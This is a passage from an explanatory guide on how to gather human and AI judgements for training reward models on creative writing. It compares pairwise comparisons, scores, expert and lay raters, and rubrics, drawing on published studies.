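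A comparison also doesn't show whether either story is good, and if the form has only two buttons, raters must choose one even when they find the stories equal. A small but noticeable difference may then determine their choice. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this with four AI judges in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. They asked the judges to assess only whether responses followed formatting instructions that a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. They then had a model rewrite the responses to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering while still following the instructions.

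Two responses that both followed every instruction should have tied. The judges gave equal scores to 85–93% of these pairs when they scored each response separately, but declared only 2–7% tied when they compared the two responses, even though the prompt offered a tie as an option. In the comparisons, they tended to prefer the rewritten responses. In another test, the researchers took pairs of ordinary chatbot responses and rewrote the one that a judge had ranked lower. This reversed about 35% of the judges' comparisons but only 9% of the preferences inferred from their scores.

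Separate scores could look robust simply because they are coarse. For example, a judge that gave every response a 6 would never change its scores. Tripathi and colleagues partly address this by testing responses that broke one, two or three instructions. Before the worse response was rewritten to sound assertive, both formats usually identified the better one, especially when the other had broken several instructions, so the scores were not merely insensitive. After the rewriting, comparisons became much less accurate, while scores hardly changed.

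The judges were AI models, so the 35% is not an estimate for people. The test also used a criterion that made tone irrelevant, whereas in a story an assertive voice may be part of the quality. Seeing the two bear stories side by side may make a rater overvalue the bruised-pearl sky, or it may help them notice how flat the plain version is. Without a standard, nobody can tell which has happened. A developer can still check whether the ornate story's advantage shrinks when raters read and score each story separately.

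### Choosing one and scoring the other higher

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that choices and numbers can contradict each other in a systematic way. They used pairs of bets like these:

- Bet A gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- Bet B gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose A but put a higher price on B when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. This is called preference reversal. If people had been careless, they would have made the opposite reversal about as often, but they rarely did. A common explanation is that naming a price in dollars draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning.

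A rater asked to score two stories might think about visible craft and give the ornate one an 8 and the plain one a 7. If asked which is better, the same rater might think about which one they enjoyed more and pick the plain one.

Bansal and colleagues report that people's scores and direct comparisons disagreed on about 60% of 500 pairs of chatbot responses. Most of these disagreements were a tie in one format and a winner in the other, and only 14% of all pairs had opposite winners. In one pair with opposite winners, people who compared the responses preferred the denser one, while people who scored them separately penalised it for being dense and not following the instructions. But the paper also describes an opposite case, in which people scored a response higher for its density, while those comparing the responses chose on accuracy.

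Ordinary disagreement could explain much of this. Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement between people on comparisons, giving half credit when only one side said "equal". Applying the same rule to their data on scores and comparisons gives about 63%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 62.7% comes from checking one rater against the combined verdict of three others. Still, the data do not show that changing the format causes more disagreement than changing the rater. To isolate the effect of format, the same people would have to judge each pair in both formats, and also twice in the same format.

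Even so, the betting experiments are a good reason not to assume that a score and a choice measure the same thing. A developer who converts scores into comparisons and adds them to a set of direct comparisons may be mixing answers to different questions. It is safer to label each judgement with its format and check whether the formats favour different kinds of story.

When comparisons and scores conflict, the way people will use the model may help decide between them. Someone choosing from four generated images is comparing them, but a person who asks a chatbot for a bedtime story usually sees only one, so scoring each story on its own is arguably closer to their experience.

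### Formats compared in training

Bansal and colleagues also trained reward models on each format, using scores and comparisons from the AI model GPT-3.5-Turbo because they had too few human judgements. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca-7B wrote 64 responses and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. People then judged the picks against responses from an older OpenAI model.

When people compared responses directly, Alpaca-7B won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with one trained on scores, and 45.1% with one trained on comparisons. When people scored the responses separately, the gains over using no reward model were 5.0 points for training on scores and 4.3 for training on comparisons. The researchers conclude that an evaluation favours models trained on feedback in the same format, but a difference of 0.7 points is well within sampling error for 553 instructions.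 Training on comparisons rather than scores seems to have helped when people compared responses, but made no clear difference when they scored them.

A test's format can also favour particular AI judges. Nam and colleagues found that AI judges matched the teachers better when asked to pick the odd one out than when asked for similarity scores, but the teachers had also been picking the odd one out.

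In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues examined how finely a scale should divide people's judgements. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to each rate five AI responses to prompts about gender. Participants rated toxicity and four other qualities on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers made three versions of the toxicity data: the original ratings, a three-point version, and a binary version without the neutral ratings. They trained seven language models on each version with DPO, and GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' responses for toxicity from 0 to 1.

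Average toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point data, 0.225 with the three-point data and 0.198 with the binary data. The five-point reduction is about 22% larger than the binary one. Ali and colleagues conclude that binary labels waste information about people's preferences.

Everyone in the study rated responses on a five-point scale, and the researchers converted those ratings to three-point and binary ones afterwards. They acknowledge in the extended version of the paper that this may not preserve the ratings' meaning. The study therefore measures what is lost by merging categories and dropping neutral answers, and people might answer differently if they saw only two options. Because DPO learns from pairs of responses, part of the finer scale's benefit may come from separating responses that would otherwise tie. The study did not collect direct comparisons, so it cannot show that scores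 are better than comparisons.

Toxicity also differs from taste in that Ali and colleagues could give raters a definition of it, and less toxicity was the agreed goal. Raters still disagreed a good deal, with an alpha of 0.33 to 0.44 within the demographic groups tested. A good story has no comparable definition to give to raters or to the AI model that scores the results. A finer scale for stories might record more about people's preferences, or only more about how each person uses numbers.

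### Ties, strengths, rankings and edits

"Equally good" and "cannot tell" need separate buttons because they call for different treatment. If a rater finds two stories equally good, their scores should be close together. Bansal and colleagues dropped such pairs, since the usual loss needs a winner, but a developer can instead count half a vote for each story:

loss = −½ log σ(r_A − r_B) − ½ log σ(r_B − r_A)

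This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. An answer of "cannot tell" provides no evidence about the gap between the scores, so the developer should leave those pairs out, as Christiano and colleagues did. A third button for "both are bad" would recover some of the information that a comparison leaves out.

Raters paid by the item may use the tie button to save time. Including a few pairs with an obvious winner will show who does this. Some developers remove the tie option. Lambert notes that some early RLHF projects used an eight-point comparison scale with no midpoint, so raters had to favour one response.

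Such scales also record strength of preference, for example "slightly better" or "much better". Lambert adds that developers often reduce these labels to a plain winner when they train the reward model. They could keep the information by requiring a larger gap, or margin m, for stronger preferences:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

When the gap between the scores is 1, the loss is 0.31 if m is 0 and 0.69 if m is 1, so training pushes harder to separate a pair that a rater called "much better". But strength labels, like scores, depend on each rater's private scale, so two raters who prefer the same story may disagree on whether it is "much better" or "slightly better".

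Image generators such as Midjourney show several outputs and record which one the user selects. Choosing the best of four outputs yields three comparisons, one between the winner and each of the others, but does not show how the others rank. Ranking all four yields six comparisons. The comparisons are not independent, because a rater who misjudges one output may get every comparison involving it wrong.

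A judge's choice between two responses can also depend on which other responses are shown with them. Tripathi and colleagues had two AI judges rank responses A and B alongside a third response, then replaced the third with a different one. This reversed the order of A and B in 7.1% of cases for the larger judge and 10.5% for the smaller one. When the third response came first in the list, the rates rose to 13.5% and 17.0%.

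A thumbs-up or thumbs-down from a user is a score on a two-point scale. It is easy to collect and gives some idea of whether an output was good enough. But each user decides what counts as good enough, so a harsh user may give a thumbs-down to a story that another would love.

Raters can also edit the output. A rater who cuts the phrase "bruised pearl" shows which words they disliked, which neither a score nor a choice does. The original and the edited version form a new training pair, in which the edited one is presumably better. Editing takes longer, though, and editors are likely to favour their own changes, so another rater should compare the two versions without knowing which is which. Developers can train a reward model on edits by experts, although those edits reflect the experts' tastes.

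### Which format to use

When raters share no standard, pairwise comparison is usually the best starting point for training, because it removes differences in how leniently raters score the stories. Some purposes need another format or an extra question.

| What the developer wants to know | Suitable format | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two stories a rater prefers | Pairwise comparison with "equal" and "cannot tell" | Randomise which story comes first |
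| Whether a story is good enough to show anyone | Scalar rating or a yes-or-no question | Give raters graded examples, and have several people score each story |
| Whether showy features win only side by side | Separate scores as well as comparisons | Use the same raters for both, and repeat some items in each format |
| How much better one story is | Comparison with strength labels | Check how each rater uses the labels |
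| Which of many outputs to keep | Best of several, or a ranking | Vary the set of alternatives |
| What to change in a promising draft | Edits | Ask someone else to compare the versions |

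## Choosing the judges: general readers or experts

Which of the two bear stories is preferred also depends on who reads them. Fiction editors might reject the bruised-pearl sky as overwritten, while parents who would ask a chatbot for a bedtime story might love it. If one developer hired the editors and another hired the parents, they could ask the same question about the same pairs and still end up with reward models that favour opposite stories.

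### The same passages, different winners

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, measured how much the judgments of experts and general readers can differ. The experts were 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The general readers were 516 people with college degrees, recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay.

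The writers first produced the human passages, each imitating one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie, in up to 450 words. The writers worked from 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a summary of what the passage should contain. Three AI models received the same instructions. The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the books of each of 30 living authors and had each copy write a passage in its author's style.

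Readers then saw a human passage and an AI passage with the same content and chose the better-written one. The passages appeared in random order, and readers were not told who wrote either. Three writers and about 20 general readers judged each pair, and no writer judged their own work.

| AI passage, judged against a human one | Writers chose the AI | General readers chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
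| GPT-4o, prompted | 19.3% | 62.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 43.3% | 59.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 19.3% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on the author's books | 57.8% | 69.9% |

The groups disagreed most about prompted GPT-4o, which lost four times out of five among writers but won three times out of five among general readers. The writers chose Claude's passages much more often than GPT-4o's. The 95% confidence interval for Claude's win rate among them runs from 33% to 54%, so they may have been almost indifferent. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred GPT-4o's passages, the writers by a smaller margin.

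The writers also agreed with each other far more than general readers did. Their kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was 0.41 for the prompted passages and 0.67 for the fine-tuned ones, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 for general readers. A kappa of 0.08 means that two general readers picked the same passage about 55% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

In a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) examined the reasons the writers and 131 lay readers gave for their choices. Lay readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, and often called a passage "easier to follow". The writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and how these served the passage's meaning.

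Part of the difference may come from the form's instructions, which were to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness, with fluency described as "natural and smooth writing". A general reader who followed them literally might choose a smooth AI passage over a rougher human one that they enjoyed more. The writers saw the same instructions but may have relied more on their own idea of quality.

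Chakrabarty and colleagues also had GPT-4o correct the grammar and awkward constructions in the fine-tuned passages before anyone judged them. All the passages were short, so readers could not judge plot or character development over a whole story. The models were already old when the researchers revised the paper in 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence of how today's models would do. The difference between the groups is more likely to last than any particular model's score, but nobody can be sure without repeating the study.

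### What each group would teach a reward model

The Bradley–Terry formula turns these percentages into differences in reward. Based on the writers' choices, prompted GPT-4o scores 1.43 below the human passages on average. Based on the general readers' choices, it scores 0.49 above them. A reward model isn't given the author of a passage, so it would have to fit these choices using features of the text. The writers' choices would lower the reward for whatever features distinguish prompted GPT-4o from a trained writer, and the general readers' choices would raise it, so policies trained on the two rewards would move in opposite directions on those features.

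Chakrabarty and colleagues did not train reward models, so this is an inference from their percentages. RLHF also normally compares two AI outputs, and the groups might disagree less when no human passage is involved.

If judgements from the two groups are pooled, the proportion from writers would decide which kind of prose earns the higher reward, and a developer may have set that proportion to fit the budget. The study collected 150 judgements from writers and 950 from general readers on the pairs with prompted GPT-4o. Together they favour the AI passage 56% of the time, which hides the writers' strong disagreement. At the same rates of preference, the pooled judgements would favour the AI passage as long as writers supplied less than about 28% of them.

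The researchers' results for individual authors show how easily one group of judges can dominate a pooled result. General readers made 63 of the 72 judgements for each author. The pooled judgements favoured the AI's imitation of Cheryl Strayed 93% of the time and its imitation of Kazuo Ishiguro 49% of the time. These percentages mostly reflect general readers' preferences, and the writers who served as judges could have ranked the authors quite differently.

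Recording only the majority verdict on each pair also distorts the data, by making preferences look stronger than they are. Individual writers chose the human passage over a prompted AI one about 73% of the time, averaged across the three models. Chakrabarty and Dhillon, who counted the majority among three writers, report that the human passage won 82.7% of the time. When each writer is more likely than not to choose the human passage, a majority of three will choose it even more often. In Bradley–Terry terms, the gap grows from about 1.0 to 1.6, although no one's preference has become stronger. A developer should therefore keep the individual votes and record which group each one came from.

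### Larger audiences

Other studies have also found that ordinary readers like AI fiction, at least when they aren't told that an AI wrote it. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University ran one of the largest, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The researchers told each participant, sometimes falsely, that a human or an AI had written the story.

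On average, participants rated the ChatGPT stories higher for quality and engagement. They also gave higher ratings to stories they believed a person had written. *Bot or not*, apparently an earlier version of this work, reports the same two results for 1,498 adults.

The study had many participants but few stories. With only three human stories, one weak choice could lower the human average a lot, and recruiting another thousand readers would not fix that. The study is better evidence about the effect of the label, because the researchers could attach either label to the same story.

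That effect has appeared repeatedly. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT's stories were nearly as good as human ones, and readers marked down any story they thought came from AI. PsyPost's *people consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports on 16 experiments, with 27,491 participants in total, that investigated the same penalty.

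RLHF raters usually know that a model wrote everything they see. If knowing this lowers both bear stories' scores equally, comparing the stories cancels the effect. But if one story sounds more like a chatbot, the rater may mark it down for reminding them that a model wrote it. Someone who read the same sentence in a magazine would not have that reason to object. It is debatable whether a developer should remove this reaction. Chatbot users also know that a model wrote what they are reading, but if someone publishes the story under their own name, their readers may not.

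The New York Times ran a much bigger comparison in March 2026, an online quiz with five pairs of short passages. According to SmarterX, a company that writes about AI, the human passages were by Cormac McCarthy, Ursula K. Le Guin, Carl Sagan, Hilary Mantel and Elizabeth Bishop, and the AI passages were by Claude Opus 4.5. More than 86,000 people took part, and 54% preferred the AI's writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite the quiz as independent support for their findings.

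The quiz is fairly weak support. The newspaper had asked the AI to choose a strong piece of existing writing and then write its own version. *AI or Humans?* (2026), a blog post about the quiz, objects that the AI therefore chose the writing it was compared with, that some of the human samples were not especially good, and that readers of modern American poetry would recognise one of them at once. FlowingData, a data and visualisation site, points out that short, isolated passages don't require sustained coherence, and suggests that human writers would probably still do better in longer pieces.

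Participants also chose to take a quiz about AI writing and knew that each pair contained an AI passage, so some will have tried to pick the human one out of loyalty. With 86,000 readers, the standard error on the 54% is under 0.2 percentage points, but that precision applies only to these visitors' opinions of these five pairs. Five different pairs might have given 45% or 60%.

### Whether experts share a standard

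The case for hiring experts is much stronger if they agree with each other. In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile made such agreement the basis of a way to measure creativity, the consensual assessment technique. *DesignTaste* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated visual design, describes the technique as relying on independent judgements by people familiar with the field. The experts rate a set of works relative to one another, without being given a definition of creativity. If their ratings agree, the average is used as the measure.

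Studies that use the technique commonly report high agreement, above 0.7 or 0.8. These figures usually describe the reliability of the whole panel's average rating, not that of a single expert. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if the average of ten judges has a reliability of 0.8, the reliability of a single judge is only about 0.29.

Experts sometimes agree quite closely even as individuals, as the 28 writers did. Their kappa of 0.67 for the fine-tuned passages corresponds to choosing the same passage about 84% of the time. They also noticed some of the same details. Of the three who explained their verdicts on one pair, two independently complained about the same metaphor involving uncooked spaghetti. General readers with no shared standard would be unlikely to overlap in this way.

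But these writers had a lot in common besides expertise. They were 25 to 35 years old, lived in the United States and had nearly all studied in the same kind of programme. One, explaining why a human imitation of Junot Díaz was closer to the original than an AI's, wrote that "The Original and Excerpt 1 show, whereas Excerpt 2 tells". "Show, don't tell" is a famous maxim of American writing courses. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite Mark McGurl's history of those courses, which describes it as a slogan of the 1940s and 1950s that then gave way to "Find your voice". They call the later slogan effectively the opposite. If teachers can replace the maxim within a generation, a reward model trained on their graduates' judgments will preserve the taste of a particular decade.

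Shared training does not guarantee agreement either. The professional designers in the study by Zhu and colleagues had an alpha of only about 0.19. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) describes an even clearer case from outside the arts. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health, scoring eight qualities from 1 to 5 with written descriptions of every score. Before rating, they practised together and discussed their differences in a 90-minute session.

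Reliability was poor on all eight qualities. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Researchers often treat anything below 0.40 as poor. Raters disagreed most about responses on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least about those on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

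Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists wanted different things from a response. Expert A cared most about whether it could hurt someone, and accepted a safe but limited answer. Expert B worried that a cold, generic answer would make the person close the chat and not seek help. Expert C thought that advice suited to one culture might be wrong in another, and set the strictest standard overall.

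The experts disagreed most about whether a response was clear about the limits of an AI. Expert A accepted a response that suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Expert C wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Few responses gave one, so C scored 332 of the 360 responses at 2. Of the 170 responses that A scored 4, C scored 163 at 2. From the scores alone, C might seem inattentive, and the rule behind them became clear only in an interview.

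Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such scores produces a compromise that matches nobody's clinical judgement. On the limits of an AI, A gave an average score of 3.8 and C gave 2.1. A reward model trained to predict scores near 3 would rate most responses as mediocre, although A found them good and C inadequate.

Their evidence for three fully coherent philosophies is less solid. The paper describes 5 as the best score on every quality, but later treats high harm scores as meaning more harm. C's harm scores were close to 5. If that means C thought the responses dangerous, it fits the picture of a consistently strict judge. It fits less well if 5 was the best score, because C then thought the responses very safe. There were also only three psychiatrists, and people interviewed after a task may make their choices sound more logical than they were at the time.

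Some of the disagreement also arose because some psychiatrists scored more leniently than others, and asking them to compare responses directly would have removed that part. But comparisons would not resolve the disagreement when one psychiatrist prefers the safer response and another prefers the warmer one.

These results conflict with Amabile's less than they appear to. The overall reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings was 0.27. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average rating of ten similar psychiatrists would have a reliability of about 0.79, which a creativity researcher could reasonably report as high agreement. Much the same level of individual disagreement can therefore appear as high or low agreement, depending on whether researchers report the reliability of the panel's average or of a single judge. Developers who collect one expert's opinion per item need the single-judge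 figure.

How much experts agree also depends on the question. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026) asks professionals three separate questions about AI-generated creative work: whether it follows the prompt, whether it is usable, and whether it is visually appealing. The researchers expect experts to share criteria for some questions and to differ legitimately on others because of personal taste or creative intent. Editors might similarly agree that the bear's route home makes no sense but disagree about the sky.

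Even a single expert's standard can change. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers a few weeks after the judging and told them when they had chosen AI passages over human ones. Some began to question the criteria they had used, and many said they could no longer confidently tell high-quality AI writing from human writing. They also put less weight on the text and more on the writer's process and intention. They did not judge the passages again, but they might have chosen differently. A reward model trained only on the text could not learn a preference based on the writer's process.

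### Better-informed taste, or one group's taste

David Hume gave the classic defence of experts in his 1757 essay "Of the Standard of Taste". He argued that some people judge art better than others because they perceive finer details, have more practice, have compared many works and can put their prejudices aside. The joint verdict of these people is the standard of taste. On this view, the general readers missed something when they chose prompted GPT-4o, and their taste was not as good as the experts'.

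This argument is stronger for AI writing. A general reader in an experiment sees a few passages and may find a stock metaphor in one of them pleasant, but someone who uses a chatbot every day will see the same metaphor many times. Writers and editors have already read enough to be tired of it, so their reaction today may reasonably predict how regular users will react in six months. If so, a developer could hire experts for the users' benefit, without claiming that expert taste is superior in itself.

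The argument against relying on experts is that most users aren't experts and haven't asked anyone to improve their taste. A parent who wants a cosy story about a bear to read to a tired child may find an MFA graduate's favourite version bleak or confusing, and can sensibly prefer one that is easy to follow. Chakrabarty and colleagues regard their college-educated readers as broadly representative of people who buy books, and those readers clearly preferred the prompted AI text for quality. A developer would need a better reason than the writers' credentials to overrule those readers.

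However, general readers on a research website differ from actual users. The study's participants all had degrees, were born in the United States or the United Kingdom, and had a perfect record on the platform. None were children, few had learned English later in life, and none were reading a story they had asked for. Recruiting actual users would address the complaint about elitism more directly than recruiting any convenient group of non-experts.

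A developer can partly test whether experts are better informed. General readers could choose between two stories, read a writer's short objection to their favourite, and then choose again. If many changed their minds, the writer had probably noticed something they also care about, whereas readers who understood the objection and kept their choice like different things. Some people would switch out of politeness or deference, so another group should read an equally confident objection to the story they rejected. Comparing the groups would show how much of the switching came from the quality of the reasons. The test would not settle what to do about the readers who kept their choice.

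The choice of judges depends on the product. For a tool that helps novelists revise their drafts, professional writers closely resemble the users, so their judgement should count heavily. For bedtime stories, parents and children should decide which story is more enjoyable, and an editor can check for contradictions and dropped plotlines. A general chatbot serves both professional writers and general readers, and if it is trained on a single reward, it will disappoint one group wherever they disagree. Experts can also write criteria for other people to apply, which takes far less of their time.

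### Cost, tiredness and borrowed opinions

Experts cost more per judgement but may not cost more for the same amount of information. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid writers $75 for ten comparisons of quality, or $7.50 each, and paid general readers about $15 an hour. If a comparison takes five minutes, a general reader's judgement costs about $1.25, a sixth as much as a writer's.

But the general readers agreed so little that a developer would need many more of them. If we treat kappa as the reliability of one judge, three writers gave a verdict on a prompted pair with a reliability of about 0.68, and matching that would take about 24 general readers. The three writers would cost $22.50 and the 24 readers $30, but a faster reading time would make the readers cheaper, so the costs are roughly comparable. The 24 readers would give a stable estimate of what general readers like, but not of what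 writers like.

Finding enough experts may be harder than paying them. A dataset of 50,000 comparisons, each judged once, would cost $375,000 at the writers' rate. If 28 writers split the work evenly and spent five minutes on each comparison, each would need about 150 hours.

Few people can read that much similar prose with steady attention. Ten comparisons of passages at the maximum length contain 9,000 words, and the psychiatrists each gave 2,880 scores. A tired judge may stop reading passages to the end or start to rely on the opening sentence. Expertise does not obviously prevent this, and might make it worse if experienced readers trust their first impressions. Short sessions help, and repeating pairs can show when a judge's attention is slipping.

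Raters can also avoid reading the stories by asking a chatbot which is better. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite earlier research showing that crowd workers widely used language models for writing tasks. They therefore asked every judge for a two- or three-sentence explanation based on the passages, and checked the explanations with Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. They excluded anyone who had used AI to write the explanations, along with anyone who spent under 30 seconds on a comparison.

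This catches a rater who pastes in a chatbot's explanation, but not one who takes the chatbot's verdict and writes the reason in their own words. The usual checks on raters may not help either. A chatbot can often repeat its choice when a pair comes back, and it can easily tell a coherent story from one with its paragraphs shuffled, so a rater who relies on it may look more careful than an honest one.

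If many raters consulted the same chatbot, they would agree with each other unusually often. The general readers' kappa of 0.08 makes it unlikely that most of them did, though a minority could have. A sudden rise in agreement on questions of taste should therefore worry a developer as much as a fall. Developers can check by having popular chatbots judge the same pairs and seeing whether any rater matches one of them much more closely than other people do. A short live session, in which the rater reads a new pair and talks through the choice, is slower but harder to fake. It is practical with 28 writers but not with 516 strangers on a website.

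## Giving raters a fixed standard

Few developers can pay editors to read every pair of stories. A developer can instead pay a few editors to write down what makes a bear story good, and have other raters apply that standard. A fixed standard makes judgements by different people on different days comparable. If raters match each story to the same written description of a 5 or a 7, differences in scores should depend more on the stories and less on each rater's own scale.

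### From an answer key to a weighted rubric

The strictest standard is a correct answer. For the bear prompt, an answer key would list three plot points: the bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home. Raters who read to the end should agree on whether a story includes them. But if the plain story and the ornate one both pass, the key doesn't help raters choose between them.

Graded example texts can give raters a fixed standard. The developer has editors agree on an example story for each grade from 1 to 5, and raters give each new story the grade of the example closest to it in quality. Examples can convey a standard that editors share but cannot put into words. However, raters may match the wrong feature. If the only top-graded example is melancholy, they may start to reward melancholy. Giving them two very different examples at each grade, one plain and one ornate, makes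 this less likely.

A scale with described levels puts the differences into words. For the friendship in the bear story, the levels might be:

1. The story calls the bear and the seal friends but shows nothing of their friendship.
2. They do something together, but any two animals could have done it.
3. What they do together depends on one being a bear and the other a seal.
4. It also changes how the bear feels about going home.

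Each level adds something a rater can point to in the text. With labels such as "weak", "fair" and "good", each rater would still use their own scale. Even full descriptions don't guarantee agreement, as the three psychiatrists showed.

A checklist replaces the levels with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a five-year-old could follow the story. The answers are easy to compare and count, but a story that barely passes gets the same credit as one that passes brilliantly.

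A weighted rubric gives some criteria more points than others. Here is one for the bear story, with a rater's hypothetical answers:

| Criterion | Points | Plain story | Ornate story |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| The friendship grows out of something they do together | 3 | No | No |
| A five-year-old could follow the story read aloud | 2 | Yes | No |
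| At least one image is both surprising and apt | 2 | No | Yes |
| No description holds up the action | 3 | Yes | No |

The plain story scores 9 points out of 14 and the ornate story scores 6. If the developer raises the value of a surprising image from 2 points to 6, the ornate story wins by 10 to 9, even though the rater's answers haven't changed. Editors and parents who disagree about the ornate story could therefore fill in this rubric identically and still want different weights. They would then disagree about how to write the standard instead of how to judge the stories against it.

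The data company Snorkel AI distinguishes general criteria, which developers can reuse across many tasks, from criteria tailored to one task. "No description holds up the action" could apply to most children's stories, but the criterion about the seal wouldn't apply to a ghost story. Specific criteria leave less to interpretation, but someone has to write new ones for every prompt.

### Reliable answers to the wrong question

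The easiest way to make raters agree is to ask them about something obvious. The journalist Jasmine Sun's newsletter post *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors* (2026) describes a "Writing Evaluator" for the data company Scale AI who was told to count exclamation marks to assess tone and to grade fan fiction on its "factuality".

Raters who count exclamation marks carefully will all get the same number, so the measure is very reliable. But a rater who prefers the tone of response B must still mark A higher whenever A has the better count. The developer wanted to know how the tone struck a reader, and the form has no place to record that.

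A standard can thus raise reliability while lowering validity. A formula from the theory of psychological testing relates the two:

correlation of one rater's scores with quality = v × √ρ

Here ρ is the reliability of one rater's scores, and v is how well the average score from an unlimited number of raters would correlate with quality. Adding raters can make up for a low ρ but not for a low v. Suppose that free judgements of tone have a ρ of 0.3 and a v of 0.9, while counts of exclamation marks have a ρ of 0.99 and a v of 0.2. One rater's judgements then correlate 0.49 with quality, and one rater's counts correlate 0.20. Averaging over 20 raters raises the correlation for judgements to 0.85 but leaves the correlation for counts at 0.20.

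Nobody can measure v for stories, because there is no independent measure of quality to correlate with. A developer who tightens a rubric sees agreement rise but has no comparable figure that would show a fall in validity.

Rubrics help graders match reference scores. The research organisation RAND tested several ways of improving AI graders on open-ended tasks, including argumentative essays and biology questions. Grading with a single rubric worked best, reducing the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. But error here means distance from a reference score, so the result doesn't show that the reference scores captured everything good about the essays.

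Sun thinks the exclamation-mark problem can be fixed by having someone better write the rubric. She replies that "no one's forcing the labs to have philistines write the rubrics", and that in theory a much more sophisticated expert could write them.

RM Compare's *The Human Skill That Still Eludes AI* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that AI marking systems trained to follow rubrics will gradually narrow what people mean by good writing to what a model can reliably recognise. Originality and voice would count for less and less because they are harder to specify than structure or vocabulary. RM Compare sells software for comparative judgement, the main alternative to rubrics, and its post presents no measurements. Still, the argument applies even to rubrics written by experts, because a brilliant editor can include only criteria that other people can apply.

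A developer can check for lost validity by asking raters which story they prefer before they see the rubric. If the other story then scores higher on the rubric in 30 out of 100 pairs, someone should read those 30 pairs. Some of the raters' first choices may have been hasty, but others may reveal a quality that the rubric omits, such as humour.

### Fourteen questions for a short story

Sun's example of a better rubric is the Torrance Test of Creative Writing. Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues introduced it in *Art or Artifice?* (2023), before Tuhin Chakrabarty led the comparison of trained writers and general readers. The rubric adapts a psychological test of creative thinking that, for example, asks people for unusual uses of objects. The original test measures fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration.

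The researchers asked eight experts, including professors of creative writing, a novelist and a screenwriter, how they would assess each quality in a short story. The experts had 20 minutes to propose measures, then refined them while looking at a story from The New Yorker. They produced 126 measures, many of them similar, which three of the researchers sorted into 14 groups. The researchers chose the most fully worded measure from each group and used GPT-4 to turn it into a yes-or-no question if it wasn't one already. GPT-4 also drafted a longer explanation of each question, which three experts checked and edited.

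To try the test, the researchers took 12 stories from The New Yorker, by authors such as Haruki Murakami and Annie Ernaux, and summarised each plot in a sentence. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a story from every summary. The models tended to write too little, so the researchers had them expand each story until its length was within 200 words of the original's.

Ten new experts then judged the 48 stories without being told who had written them. Three experts read each story, answered all 14 questions and gave a reason for every answer, which produced 2,016 answers. A story's score was the number of questions an expert answered "yes".

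| Question, shortened | New Yorker stories that passed | AI stories that passed | Experts' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the elements form a unified whole? | 92% | 37% | 0.27 |
| Is the pacing balanced? | 94% | 41% | 0.39 |
| Is there a good balance of scene and summary? | 92% | 39% | 0.27 |
| Is the use of metaphor, idiom or allusion sophisticated? | 89% | 19% | 0.37 |
| Does the ending feel earned? | 92% | 20% | 0.48 |
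| Is there a good balance of inner life and outward action? | 92% | 24% | 0.32 |
| Are diverse perspectives convincing? | 72% | 15% | 0.44 |
| Are the turns both surprising and appropriate? | 89% | 20% | 0.39 |
| Is the form original? | 64% | 4% | 0.41 |
| Is the story free of clichés? | 92% | 22% | 0.40 |
| Would an average reader gain an original idea? | 75% | 10% | 0.66 |
| Is the world believable to the senses? | 94% | 39% | 0.33 |
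| Are the characters suitably developed? | 61% | 14% | 0.31 |
| Is there meaning below the surface? | 89% | 6% | 0.66 |

The New Yorker stories scored 11.9 out of 14 on average, compared with 4.2 for Claude 1.3, 3.9 for GPT-4 and 1.2 for GPT-3.5. The experts agreed moderately on individual questions, with an average kappa of 0.41, and more strongly on the totals, which correlated at 0.69. Chakrabarty and colleagues recommend that one expert answer all 14 questions about a story, because two experts may fail it on different questions but reach similar totals.

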